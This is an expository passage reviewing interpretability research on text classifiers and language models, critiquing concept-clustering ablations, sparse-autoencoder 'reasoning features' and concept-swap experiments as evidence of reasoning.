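Durrani and colleagues conclude that the networks are fragile and rely heavily on trigger words. They report no baseline of random words with these results or in the appendices. A sentence with a stray word at the front is unlike most of the training data, and some networks may change their predictions whatever the word is. If random words flipped 60% of ALBERT's positive sentences, the 77% flipped by trigger words would be much weaker evidence for this conclusion.

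In the sentiment results, flips are common in both directions. This rules out the alternative explanation that any stray word pushes a sentence towards "negative", because flips to "positive" would then be rare. For toxicity, flips are common in only one direction, so it remains possible that any stray word pushes a sentence towards "toxic".

The toxicity results may also reflect correct classification. One of the toxic concepts in BERT is a list of racial slurs. Putting a slur in front of a harmless post makes the post harmful, so the classifier should change its prediction. Adding a pleasant word to a hateful post doesn't make it harmless, so the prediction should stay the same. The 91.5% is therefore poor evidence of fragility.

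Words chosen without clustering, such as those most over-represented in negative reviews, would be as useful a baseline as random words. If they flipped as many predictions as the concept words, the concepts would have added nothing to a simple word count. The test also never manipulates a concept directly. Putting "compelling" in front of a complaint gives the word a new vector, which may fall in a different group. The experiment shows that predictions are sensitive to the kinds of words these concepts contain, but not that they depend on the groups themselves.

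### From influential words to concepts

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* introduced LACOAT (latent concept attribution), a method that explains one prediction at a time. It first clusters the training data as usual, including the CLS vectors. For a new input, it scores each token with integrated gradients, which moves from an all-zero vector to the real input in 500 small steps and adds up each token's effect on the prediction along the way. LACOAT keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together account for half of the total score.

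A logistic regression, trained to predict a token's group from its vector, assigns each of these tokens to a latent concept. ChatGPT then describes what the concept and the input have in common. In BERT's last layer, the regression picked the right sentiment group only 68% of the time, but the right group was among its top five 94% of the time. Groups lie close together in that layer, so many of its wrong picks are probably close to the right group.

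Four annotators judged explanations of 50 predictions. The concept helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases. ChatGPT's description of the concept helped in 17, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in 4. But people can find an explanation helpful even when it is wrong about the network, so the team also ran an ablation. For each input to a fine-tuned RoBERTa, they found the most influential concept and subtracted its average vector from the last-layer CLS vector. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

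| Task | Accuracy before | After subtracting the concept | Predictions flipped | Flipped by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

Random vectors are a very weak control, even though the contrast with them looks overwhelming. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that a random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction. For RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.036, so a random vector moves the representation along the line between the classes only about 4% as far as a vector of the same length pointing along that line. In the paper's own experiments, ablating a concept direction reduced the separation between concepts about 2,500 times as much as ablating a random one, and the paper attributes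 the tiny random effect to the number of dimensions.

Garg and colleagues used a harder control for their codebook method. Besides removing a random direction, they removed the direction of another code assigned to other tokens. Their measure has a different weakness, because they recorded the drop in accuracy of a new two-layer classifier trained on the CLS vectors, which may not rely on the same information as the original head.

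### Would removing the class average do the same?

A concept whose members nearly all come from positive reviews has an average vector close to the average of all positive reviews. Removing the concept may therefore just remove the information that a review is positive, whatever else the concept contains.

The earlier example can show this. Let the average positive review be (3, 0), the average of a group that praises the acting (3, 1), and the average of a group that praises the plot (3, −1). The review at h = (3, 1) belongs to the acting group. Here is its probability of being positive after each kind of removal:

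| What is removed | By subtraction | By projection |
|---|---|---|
| Acting group's average | 50% | 50% |
| Plot group's average | 50% | 77% |
| Average of all positive reviews | 50% | 50% |
| Acting average minus the positive average | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Subtraction, which LACOAT uses, doesn't distinguish the right concept from the wrong one here. Projection does a little better but doesn't distinguish the right concept from the class average. Only the last row isolates what is specific to praise for acting, and in this example the prediction doesn't depend on it.

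Real classifiers seem to be close to this situation. Nearly all the groups in RoBERTa's last layer contain a single sentiment class. In the sentiment task, the most influential last-layer token is usually CLS, so the chosen concept is a group of CLS vectors from similar reviews. Removing their average leaves little to favour either class, so the prediction becomes close to random. Random predictions would flip about half the original ones and bring accuracy to about 50%, which is roughly what happened for sentiment and toxicity. In a network with complete neural collapse, every group's average would equal its class average, so the test could not distinguish them.

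MNLI also fits this account. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* suggests that few predictions flipped because the relevant information is spread over several concepts. Another possibility is that the groups on MNLI are mostly mixed, as Durrani and colleagues found for words, so their averages don't point towards any class. The head still needs class information to get 88% right, but the chosen concept contains little of it.

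The ablation shows that the classifier depends on a direction the concept shares with its class, which is expected because training built the last layer around that direction. To show that the classifier depends on a particular concept, researchers would have to compare that concept with the class average and with other groups from the same class, or remove only the difference between the concept's group and its class.

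The experiment also doesn't test the groups of ordinary words, which make up most of the class-aligned groups that researchers have counted. No experiment in this section runs the natural test, which would be to remove such a group from the word vectors at least one layer below the top, run the remaining layers, and check whether the CLS vector still leads to the same prediction.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

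In 2026, Yu and colleagues used projection to compare concepts from their codebook method (VQLC), K-means and LACOAT. They measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed after removing the concept assigned to the input. RoBERTa was fine-tuned for each task, while Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B answered prompts without fine-tuning. Each cell lists VQLC, K-means and LACOAT in that order.

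| Task | RoBERTa | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, four classes | 0.73 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.06 / 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Toxicity, two classes | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.12 / 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.16 / 0.17 |

A confident classifier that falls to chance loses about 0.5 with two classes and 0.75 with four. RoBERTa's figures are close to those values for all three methods, although the methods divide the vectors differently. We'd expect this if most of the effect comes from the class average. The tables compare the methods only with one another and with sparse autoencoders, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

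Removing concepts doesn't always have a large effect, though. On news topics in a fine-tuned BERT, removing K-means concepts changed confidence by 0.50 and flipped 34% of predictions, while the other two methods reached 0.75 and 88%. K-means must have assigned many of those inputs to concepts that were less closely aligned with the predicted class.

The gap between RoBERTa and the prompted models is smaller when measured by flipped predictions than by changes in confidence. On film reviews, removing a concept flipped 35% to 48% of RoBERTa's predictions and 27% to 37% of Llama's. On news topics, it flipped about 35% of Llama's predictions but changed its confidence by 0.03 or less. Llama probably had little confidence in those answers to begin with, perhaps because a model that answers in text spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. Qwen's predictions were more stable, with 6% to 20%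 flipped. Fine-tuning may well make a classifier depend more on its class-aligned concepts, but a fair test would compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

VQLC had the largest effect in five of the six combinations of task and prompted model. The differences between methods are more meaningful in the prompted models than in RoBERTa, where every method is close to the chance level. VQLC's results are harder to interpret because its concept vectors are averages of the encoder's outputs, but Yu and colleagues project them out of the original representation, and directions in the two spaces may not correspond exactly.

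They also compared VQLC with sparse autoencoders trained beforehand on general text. In Qwen3.5-2B, removing a VQLC concept changed confidence on film reviews by 0.30, while removing the average of the representations that had the same strongest autoencoder feature changed it by 0.06. When they switched off autoencoder features directly, the results depended on the task and the number of features. Switching off the top five changed confidence on toxicity by 0.33, slightly more than VQLC's 0.30. An average of whole vectors contains everything those vectors share, whereas a single feature is only one component of a vector. Removing more of the vector tends to have a larger effect, so the comparison should hold the amount removed constant.

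### Tying concepts to the output

Clustering groups vectors without taking into account how the classifier's head uses them. Several other methods use the head's output to choose or rank concepts, which should make it easier to find the concepts that influence the classifier's predictions.

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, work with excerpts that the classifier assigns to one class. They put the excerpts' last-layer vectors in a table A, with one row per excerpt, and look for two smaller tables without negative entries:

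A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one excerpt. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Since no value can be negative, each vector is a sum of concepts, and no concept can cancel another. The method needs non-negative vectors, so the team added a step to RoBERTa's head that sets negative values to zero.

To rank the concepts, they randomly vary the amounts in U, rebuild the vectors, and pass them through the rest of the head. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves the concept, alone or together with others. Suppose the output is 3 × M₁ + M₂, where each M is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first term has a variance of 2.25 and the second 0.25, so the concepts' indices are 0.9 and 0.1.

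On IMDB film reviews, removing concepts in order of importance lowered the classifier's output faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. This supports the ranking, but the concepts as a set may not match what the classifier uses, because the factorisation is optimised only to reconstruct the vectors.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, show how this can go wrong in image classifiers. They started with images that a network classified perfectly and replaced the network's vectors with versions rebuilt by CRAFT, the image method that COCKATIEL extends. Accuracy on one class, trains, fell to 40%. A small error in the wrong direction is enough. In the earlier two-number example, a review at (0.1, 5) is just on the positive side, and rebuilding it as (−0.1, 5) changes the verdict even though the vector has barely moved. FACE therefore adds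 a penalty for changing the predictions:

loss = ½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p and q are the predicted probabilities before and after rebuilding, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are.

Even when the predictions are preserved, individual concepts may not matter. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) factorised the vectors of image classifiers into concepts anchored to verbal descriptions. Without the anchor, the rebuilt vectors gave the same accuracy, but removing the top concepts reduced accuracy less sharply (the score for this fell from 0.90 to 0.51).

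HI-Concept, the method of Zhao and colleagues, rewards influence directly. It compares the CLS vector with a set of learned concept vectors, sets weak matches to zero, and uses a small network, g, to rebuild the CLS vector from the remaining matches. Besides penalties for poor rebuilding, the training loss includes

−Σ |prediction with all concepts − prediction with one concept set to zero|

Minimising this term makes the predictions change as much as possible when a concept is removed. One experiment measured how accurately the rebuilt vectors recovered the predictions of a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB. Setting one HI-Concept concept to zero changed this accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for K-means and less than 0.1 for principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation.

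The K-means result seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found large effects for K-means in a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, but the two studies measure the effect differently. Zhao and colleagues average it over every concept and every review, including reviews that have little to do with the concept, while Yu and colleagues remove only the concept assigned to each input.

HI-Concept's advantage calls for some caution because training maximises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, and because it also adjusts g. The output of g has to resemble real CLS vectors when all the concepts are present, but the loss rewards a very different output when one is missing. Part of the measured influence could therefore come from g rather than the classifier. Removing the same concept directions from the original CLS vectors would help to separate the two.

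### Influential concepts and coherent ones

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on seven models and four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets. Their own method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder on the single vector that represents each input text. It also trains a small classifier to reproduce the model's predictions from a subset of the autoencoder's features, which draws the relevant features into that subset. To discourage features from responding to every input, it penalizes those that are active in more than 10% of a batch.

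They judged the concepts in three ways:

- Completeness is the share of predictions that stay the same when the concepts' reconstruction replaces the original vector.
- Causality is the share that flip when one concept is set to zero, counting only inputs in which it was active. If a concept is active in 5% of inputs and its removal flips 40% of those, its score is 40%. An average over all inputs would give it 2%.
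- Coherence is the average similarity between the texts that activate a concept, according to a separate sentence encoder. They rescale it so that scores from different datasets are comparable.

The table shows averages over the four datasets for the smallest and largest models. The team fine-tuned BERT, but for the 8-billion-parameter Llama they kept the weights fixed and trained a set of vectors to put in front of the input.

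| Method | BERT: flipped | BERT: coherence | Llama: flipped | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| Independent component analysis | 2.5% | 0.01 | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |

All five methods preserved more than 96% of BERT's predictions, so completeness is almost no help in identifying which concepts matter. HI-Concept had the highest flip rate in six of the seven models, and ClassifSAE had the most coherent concepts in six. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE's concepts were more coherent for every combination of model and task, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, ConceptSHAP, the older method that HI-Concept builds on, narrowly led in Llama.

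The flip rates behind these averages also vary widely between datasets. For BERT, HI-Concept's flip rate was 53% on news topics and under 2% on offensive tweets, where ClassifSAE reached 10%. These figures come from a single random seed, so the ranking of the methods on any one dataset may not be reliable.

Differences in how broad concepts are may explain why influence and coherence diverge. A broad concept such as "positive" strongly influences the prediction, but it is active in reviews that have little else in common. A narrow one such as "praise for a family comedy" groups similar texts, but has less influence because other concepts usually support the same prediction. In BERT, HI-Concept's concepts were active in 39% of inputs on average, compared with about 10% for ClassifSAE's.

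This also means that a low flip rate doesn't show that a concept is unused. If four concepts each add 1 to the positive score's lead, removing any one still leaves a lead of 3, and the prediction doesn't flip. Le Bail and colleagues saw something like this when they removed concepts together from a Pythia-1B model fine-tuned on news. Removing the plain autoencoder's concepts lowered accuracy only a little at first, but once all the concepts tied to a class were gone, accuracy had fallen about as much as with ClassifSAE. Testing one concept at a time would have missed most of that dependence.

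### Subtopics within a class

The narrower concepts can reveal more about a classifier than its labels do. Yu and colleagues found separate concepts in Qwen for baseball players and football clubs among sports stories, and for cancer drugs and network equipment among science and technology stories. COCKATIEL's top concepts for negative film reviews distinguish the worst films from middling ones and from boring or stupid ones, although people named these concepts after looking at the excerpts.

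Jourdan and colleagues also checked such concepts against human annotations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict only whether a beer's overall rating was high, then looked for concepts that matched passages about specific qualities. With 20 concepts, the best match had an F1 score of 69% for appearance, 48% for taste, 38% for aroma and 32% for palate. They chose each concept because it scored best on the annotated reviews, which inflates the scores. Even so, a model trained only on overall ratings had evidently kept appearance fairly distinct from the other qualities.

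These subtopics are useful when one of them explains a mistake. Le Bail and colleagues describe a news story about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball, which the fine-tuned Pythia-1B labelled "World" instead of "Sports". Three ClassifSAE concepts were active. Two were sports concepts, but the third was a strongly active "World" concept, which integrated gradients traced to "(AFP) AFP", a news agency's tag. The agency's name probably appears often in the world news stories in the training data. Deleting it from the story and running the classifier again would show whether the label depends on it.

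## Do class-aligned concepts show that a model reasons?

Class-aligned concepts alone don't show that a classifier reasons. A network could produce them by reasoning, by counting pleasant words or by memorising its training data.

Ersoy and colleagues come closest to arguing that class-aligned concepts show reasoning. They suggested that the decline in grammatical matches in the top layers of text models reflects a shift towards "task-specific reasoning", and tested this by looking for polarity concepts in fine-tuned classifiers.

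Checking whether concepts align with output classes is a sensible test of whether the final layers specialise in the task, because the concepts could have kept following grammar or sound instead. It is a poor test of reasoning, because a classifier that only counted words would also have to separate its classes before the classification head. We would therefore expect polarity concepts whether or not the model reasons. The decline in grammatical matches also appeared in pre-trained networks, which had no sentiment task to specialise in, so the polarity concepts in fine-tuned networks don't explain it.

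Ersoy and colleagues may be using "reasoning" loosely, since they describe it as representations becoming "more specialized for downstream tasks". Their results support that weaker claim.

### Encoding, use and reasoning

It helps to separate three claims:

- The final layers encode the label.
- The prediction depends on that encoding.
- The network arrived at the encoding by reasoning. In other words, it worked out an intermediate result, such as that "not" applies to "bad", and used it to reach the answer.

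There is good evidence that the final layers encode the label, at least for sentiment and hate speech. There is also fairly good evidence that predictions depend on this encoding in the CLS vector, although the ablation experiments can't separate the effect of a particular concept from that of its class average. Neither finding is much evidence of reasoning, because training sorts the final representations by class regardless of how the earlier layers processed the inputs.

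### A classifier that only adds

A classifier could score "good" +2, "bad" −2, "not" −1 and every other word 0, then call a text positive if the scores add up to more than zero.

| Text | Total | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | positive | positive |
| not good | 1 | positive | negative |
| bad | −2 | negative | negative |
| not bad | −3 | negative | positive |

The total is this classifier's last representation. K-means with two clusters would put 1 and 2 in one cluster and −3 and −2 in the other, which separates the predicted classes perfectly. The prediction also depends entirely on the total, since setting it to zero would remove all the information the classifier uses to choose a class. So the classifier encodes the predicted class and uses that encoding, but it never computes what "not" applies to.

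Researchers usually match groups to the correct labels, and by that measure each group in the table is only half right. But real reviews contain far fewer negated words than the table does. Suppose that of 100 positive texts, 96 say "good" and four say "not bad", and that of 100 negative texts, 96 say "bad" and four say "not good". The group with positive totals then contains 96 positive texts and four negative ones, so it is 96% correct and passes even the strict threshold of 95%.

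BERT does more than add up words, but some fine-tuned networks behave a little like a classifier that only adds up words. A single trigger word often flips their predictions, and one speech model rated phrases as less pleasant when they were negated, even if the negated word was unpleasant.

Pairs of phrases could show whether a classifier only adds. Let f be the positive score minus the negative score, and compare

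f(not good) − f(good) with f(not bad) − f(bad)

In a purely additive classifier, adding "not" changes the scores of "good" and "bad" by the same amount (here, −1). If "not" reversed the sentiment, the two changes would have opposite signs, such as −4 and +4. A network could still pass this test by storing "not good" and "not bad" as if each were a single word, so the test should include combinations that don't occur in the training data. Finding class-aligned groups can't replace this test, because both additive classifiers and classifiers that handle negation can have them.

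### Inference without class-aligned words

Durrani and colleagues found class-aligned groups of words for two of the three tasks they studied. They found none for MNLI, an inference task and the one that looks most like reasoning.

In the study, class-aligned groups appeared in exactly the tasks where single words are strong clues and a classifier could often succeed without much reasoning. Three tasks are too few to establish that these groups are a sign of shallow processing, and MNLI's construction works against word groups anyway. High accuracy on MNLI doesn't prove that a network draws inferences either. But the number of class-aligned groups doesn't indicate how much a classifier reasons.

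### Features that seem to detect reasoning

A similar problem arises when researchers look for reasoning inside chat models. Many train a sparse autoencoder, compare its features on reasoning text and ordinary text, and call the features whose activations differ most "reasoning features". But reasoning text also has a recognisable style, with frequent use of "wait", "first" and "let's". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or only to the style.

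They require a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive when ordinary text merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and to stay active when someone rewords the reasoning.

They also give a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Suppose the vector for a piece of reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over many other directions. The autoencoder chooses feature activities z to minimise

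‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

where the columns of W are the directions. If these are at right angles, the best solution moves every coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2, and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

For example, let a and b both be 1, let λ be 0.4, and spread g over 100 directions. The cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of its squared length. The rest of the reasoning has the same overall strength, but only about 0.1 per direction, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so only about 1% of its squared length survives. If g were spread over just four directions, about half would survive.

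Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments. It also doesn't apply directly to latent concepts, because K-means and Ward's method have no such penalty.

### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that most activated each feature and inserted some into ordinary passages, typically three per 64-token passage. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the average activities divided by their standard deviation, and kept the largest effect from eight ways of inserting the tokens.

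They report that between 45% and 90% of the features responded across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, but that range covers only the 14 main combinations. Including the eight in the appendices widens it to between 43% and 96%.

These percentages include weak responses, because a d of 0.2 was enough to count. At that threshold, if activities followed a bell curve, a passage with inserted words would activate the feature more strongly than a random ordinary passage only about 56% of the time. In the main combinations, 23% to 66% of features showed large effects, with a d of at least 0.8.

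Results for one layer of a Gemma model also suggest that the words explain only part of the features' higher activity on reasoning text. Inserting them raised the median activity from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. The average rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate the averages.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

In the main combinations, 364 features did not respond to inserted words. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of these using a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, the model generated a hypothesis about what it detects, then wrote ordinary text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 passed.

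One feature was active on a worked problem about sharing 17 sweets between two children, which began "First, I should consider the division itself." It was also strongly active on a text about assembling a bookshelf, whose writer first needs to work out which board goes at the bottom. When Gemini rewrote the sweets problem without the first-person planning, the feature was no longer active, although the text still included the division of 17 by 2 and the remainder of 1. The feature seems to detect people announcing what they will do next.

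The paraphrase is the better evidence, because working out which board goes at the bottom is arguably reasoning, and a genuine reasoning feature might respond to it too. Some of the other paraphrases are weaker evidence because they state a conclusion without the steps that led to it.

The procedure is also very strict. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind per feature, and the search stopped once three of each had worked. Ma and colleagues don't report trying it on features whose meaning is uncontroversial, such as one for a particular country. If those features also failed, the score of zero out of 248 would be weaker evidence about reasoning.

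In a small additional experiment, they amplified three of the features while a model answered difficult questions. Accuracy never improved. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The amplification probably disrupted the model's answers in general, so the result is weak evidence about what the features represent.

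Ma and colleagues tested individual features of generative models, and chose features that separate two kinds of text. They didn't test clusters, or classifiers fine-tuned for sentiment, so their percentages don't apply to class-aligned concepts. They also note that reasoning could be spread across many features, or mixed with cues in a single feature. But in both cases, anything that regularly accompanies a label can produce a cluster or feature that matches the label, and only further tests can show what it responds to.

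### Changing a step to change the answer

Concepts can still be part of a good case that a model reasons if researchers find one that represents an intermediate step, show that changing it changes the answer in the way the proposed reasoning implies, and show that the effect persists when the input is reworded.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They conclude that the model worked out the state first, but also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They caution that their published examples are success cases, and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

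Anthropic published a more systematic study in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every word in a model's vocabulary, the team calculated a direction at each layer. Moving a vector slightly in that direction makes the model more likely, on average across a thousand texts, to produce the word immediately or later. The team then looked for words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

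One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The middle layers represented "spider", and the model answered 8. To replace spider with ant, the team measured how much of each direction the vector h contained and exchanged the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. If h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", h′ contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of h stays the same. After this swap, the model answered 6.

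The team repeated the test on 50 prompts that required two facts in sequence, each time replacing a concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A random change to the vector would be very unlikely to produce a specific answer such as the number of legs on an ant, so even 54% is strong evidence that these concepts influence the answers.

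The swap might have worked only because the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6". To check, the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. It also considers an alternative explanation, that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne combines a general sense of "Frenchness" with "capital city" without first identifying France. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely because of the difference in timing. But for some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the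 alternative may be correct in some cases.

### Does the effect survive rewording?

The Anthropic team only partly tested rewording. In one experiment, they built the vector for an intermediate concept from other prompts, which gave different clues to the concept and asked different questions about it. Swapping the component of this vector along the word directions still produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials on 90 prompts, so the representation of an intermediate concept is not tied to one phrasing.

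In another experiment, they made the same swap with different questions. If they replaced France with China, for example, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question templates, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. A complete test would also apply the same swap to many phrasings of the same question.

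The failed swaps are hard to interpret because the directions are approximate, so a swap may leave much of the original concept in place. The model may also have reached the answer by another route, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Despite these uncertainties, the study comes close to the standard for evidence of reasoning, though the reasoning in most of its tests consists only of looking up two facts in order.

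### Present but unused

In the same study, a concept was present during every task but affected only some of them. When Sonnet 4.5 processed passages in Spanish and other languages, the name of the language appeared in its middle layers whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the vectors changed the answer when the question asked for the language, or for a famous author who wrote in it. But after the swap, the model could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Finding "Spanish" in the vectors therefore does not show which tasks depend on it.

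Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) describe a related case in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. A model answered that Noor was the youngest in both a consistent puzzle and a self-contradictory one. Its vectors for the second puzzle represented "contradiction between the statements", but its answer did not reflect this.

Small models trained on artificial tasks allow stricter tests, because researchers know every correct intermediate value. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer network to do arithmetic in a series of internal steps before answering. With numbers that wrap around at 50, the short version of the task is

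s₂ = x₁·x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂·x₃ + 1

The value of s₂ was readable at all six internal steps. To see where the network used it, Liang and Pan ran the network with a wrong x₂ and restored the correct vectors at a single step in each run. This recovered many of the correct answers at the first two steps but none at the later ones, where the value was still readable but the network had already used it.

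With four or more calculations in a row, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. The network may not need the others, because wrapping around at 50 can erase earlier information. For example, multiplying by 25 always gives 0 or 25, depending only on whether the number was even or odd. A correct answer to a multi-step problem therefore doesn't show that a network went through every step.

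### What this would mean for a classifier

The top layers, where most class-aligned concepts appear, are a poor place to look for intermediate steps. In the Claude models, the last few layers mainly represented the word the model was about to output. *MicroLens* (2026) shows that, in another language model, an intermediate step can abruptly stop affecting the answer. Replacing the vector for "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" up to layer 21. From layer 22 onwards, the replacement had no effect because the vectors for later words already contained the information.

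Testing a sentiment classifier would require a similar experiment in its middle layers. In a review that says "not bad", researchers could look for a concept that represents the unpleasantness of "bad" and replace it with one that represents the pleasantness of "good". If the classifier applies "not" to the word's sentiment, its prediction should change from positive to negative. In the additive classifier, the same swap would raise the total from −3 to 1 and change the prediction from negative to positive. If the prediction didn't change, the network might have stored "not bad" as a single unit or combined the two words in an earlier layer.

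The researchers would then repeat the swap with "hardly bad", "far from bad" and negations that are rare in the training data. Neither Durrani and colleagues nor Ersoy and colleagues ran an experiment like this.
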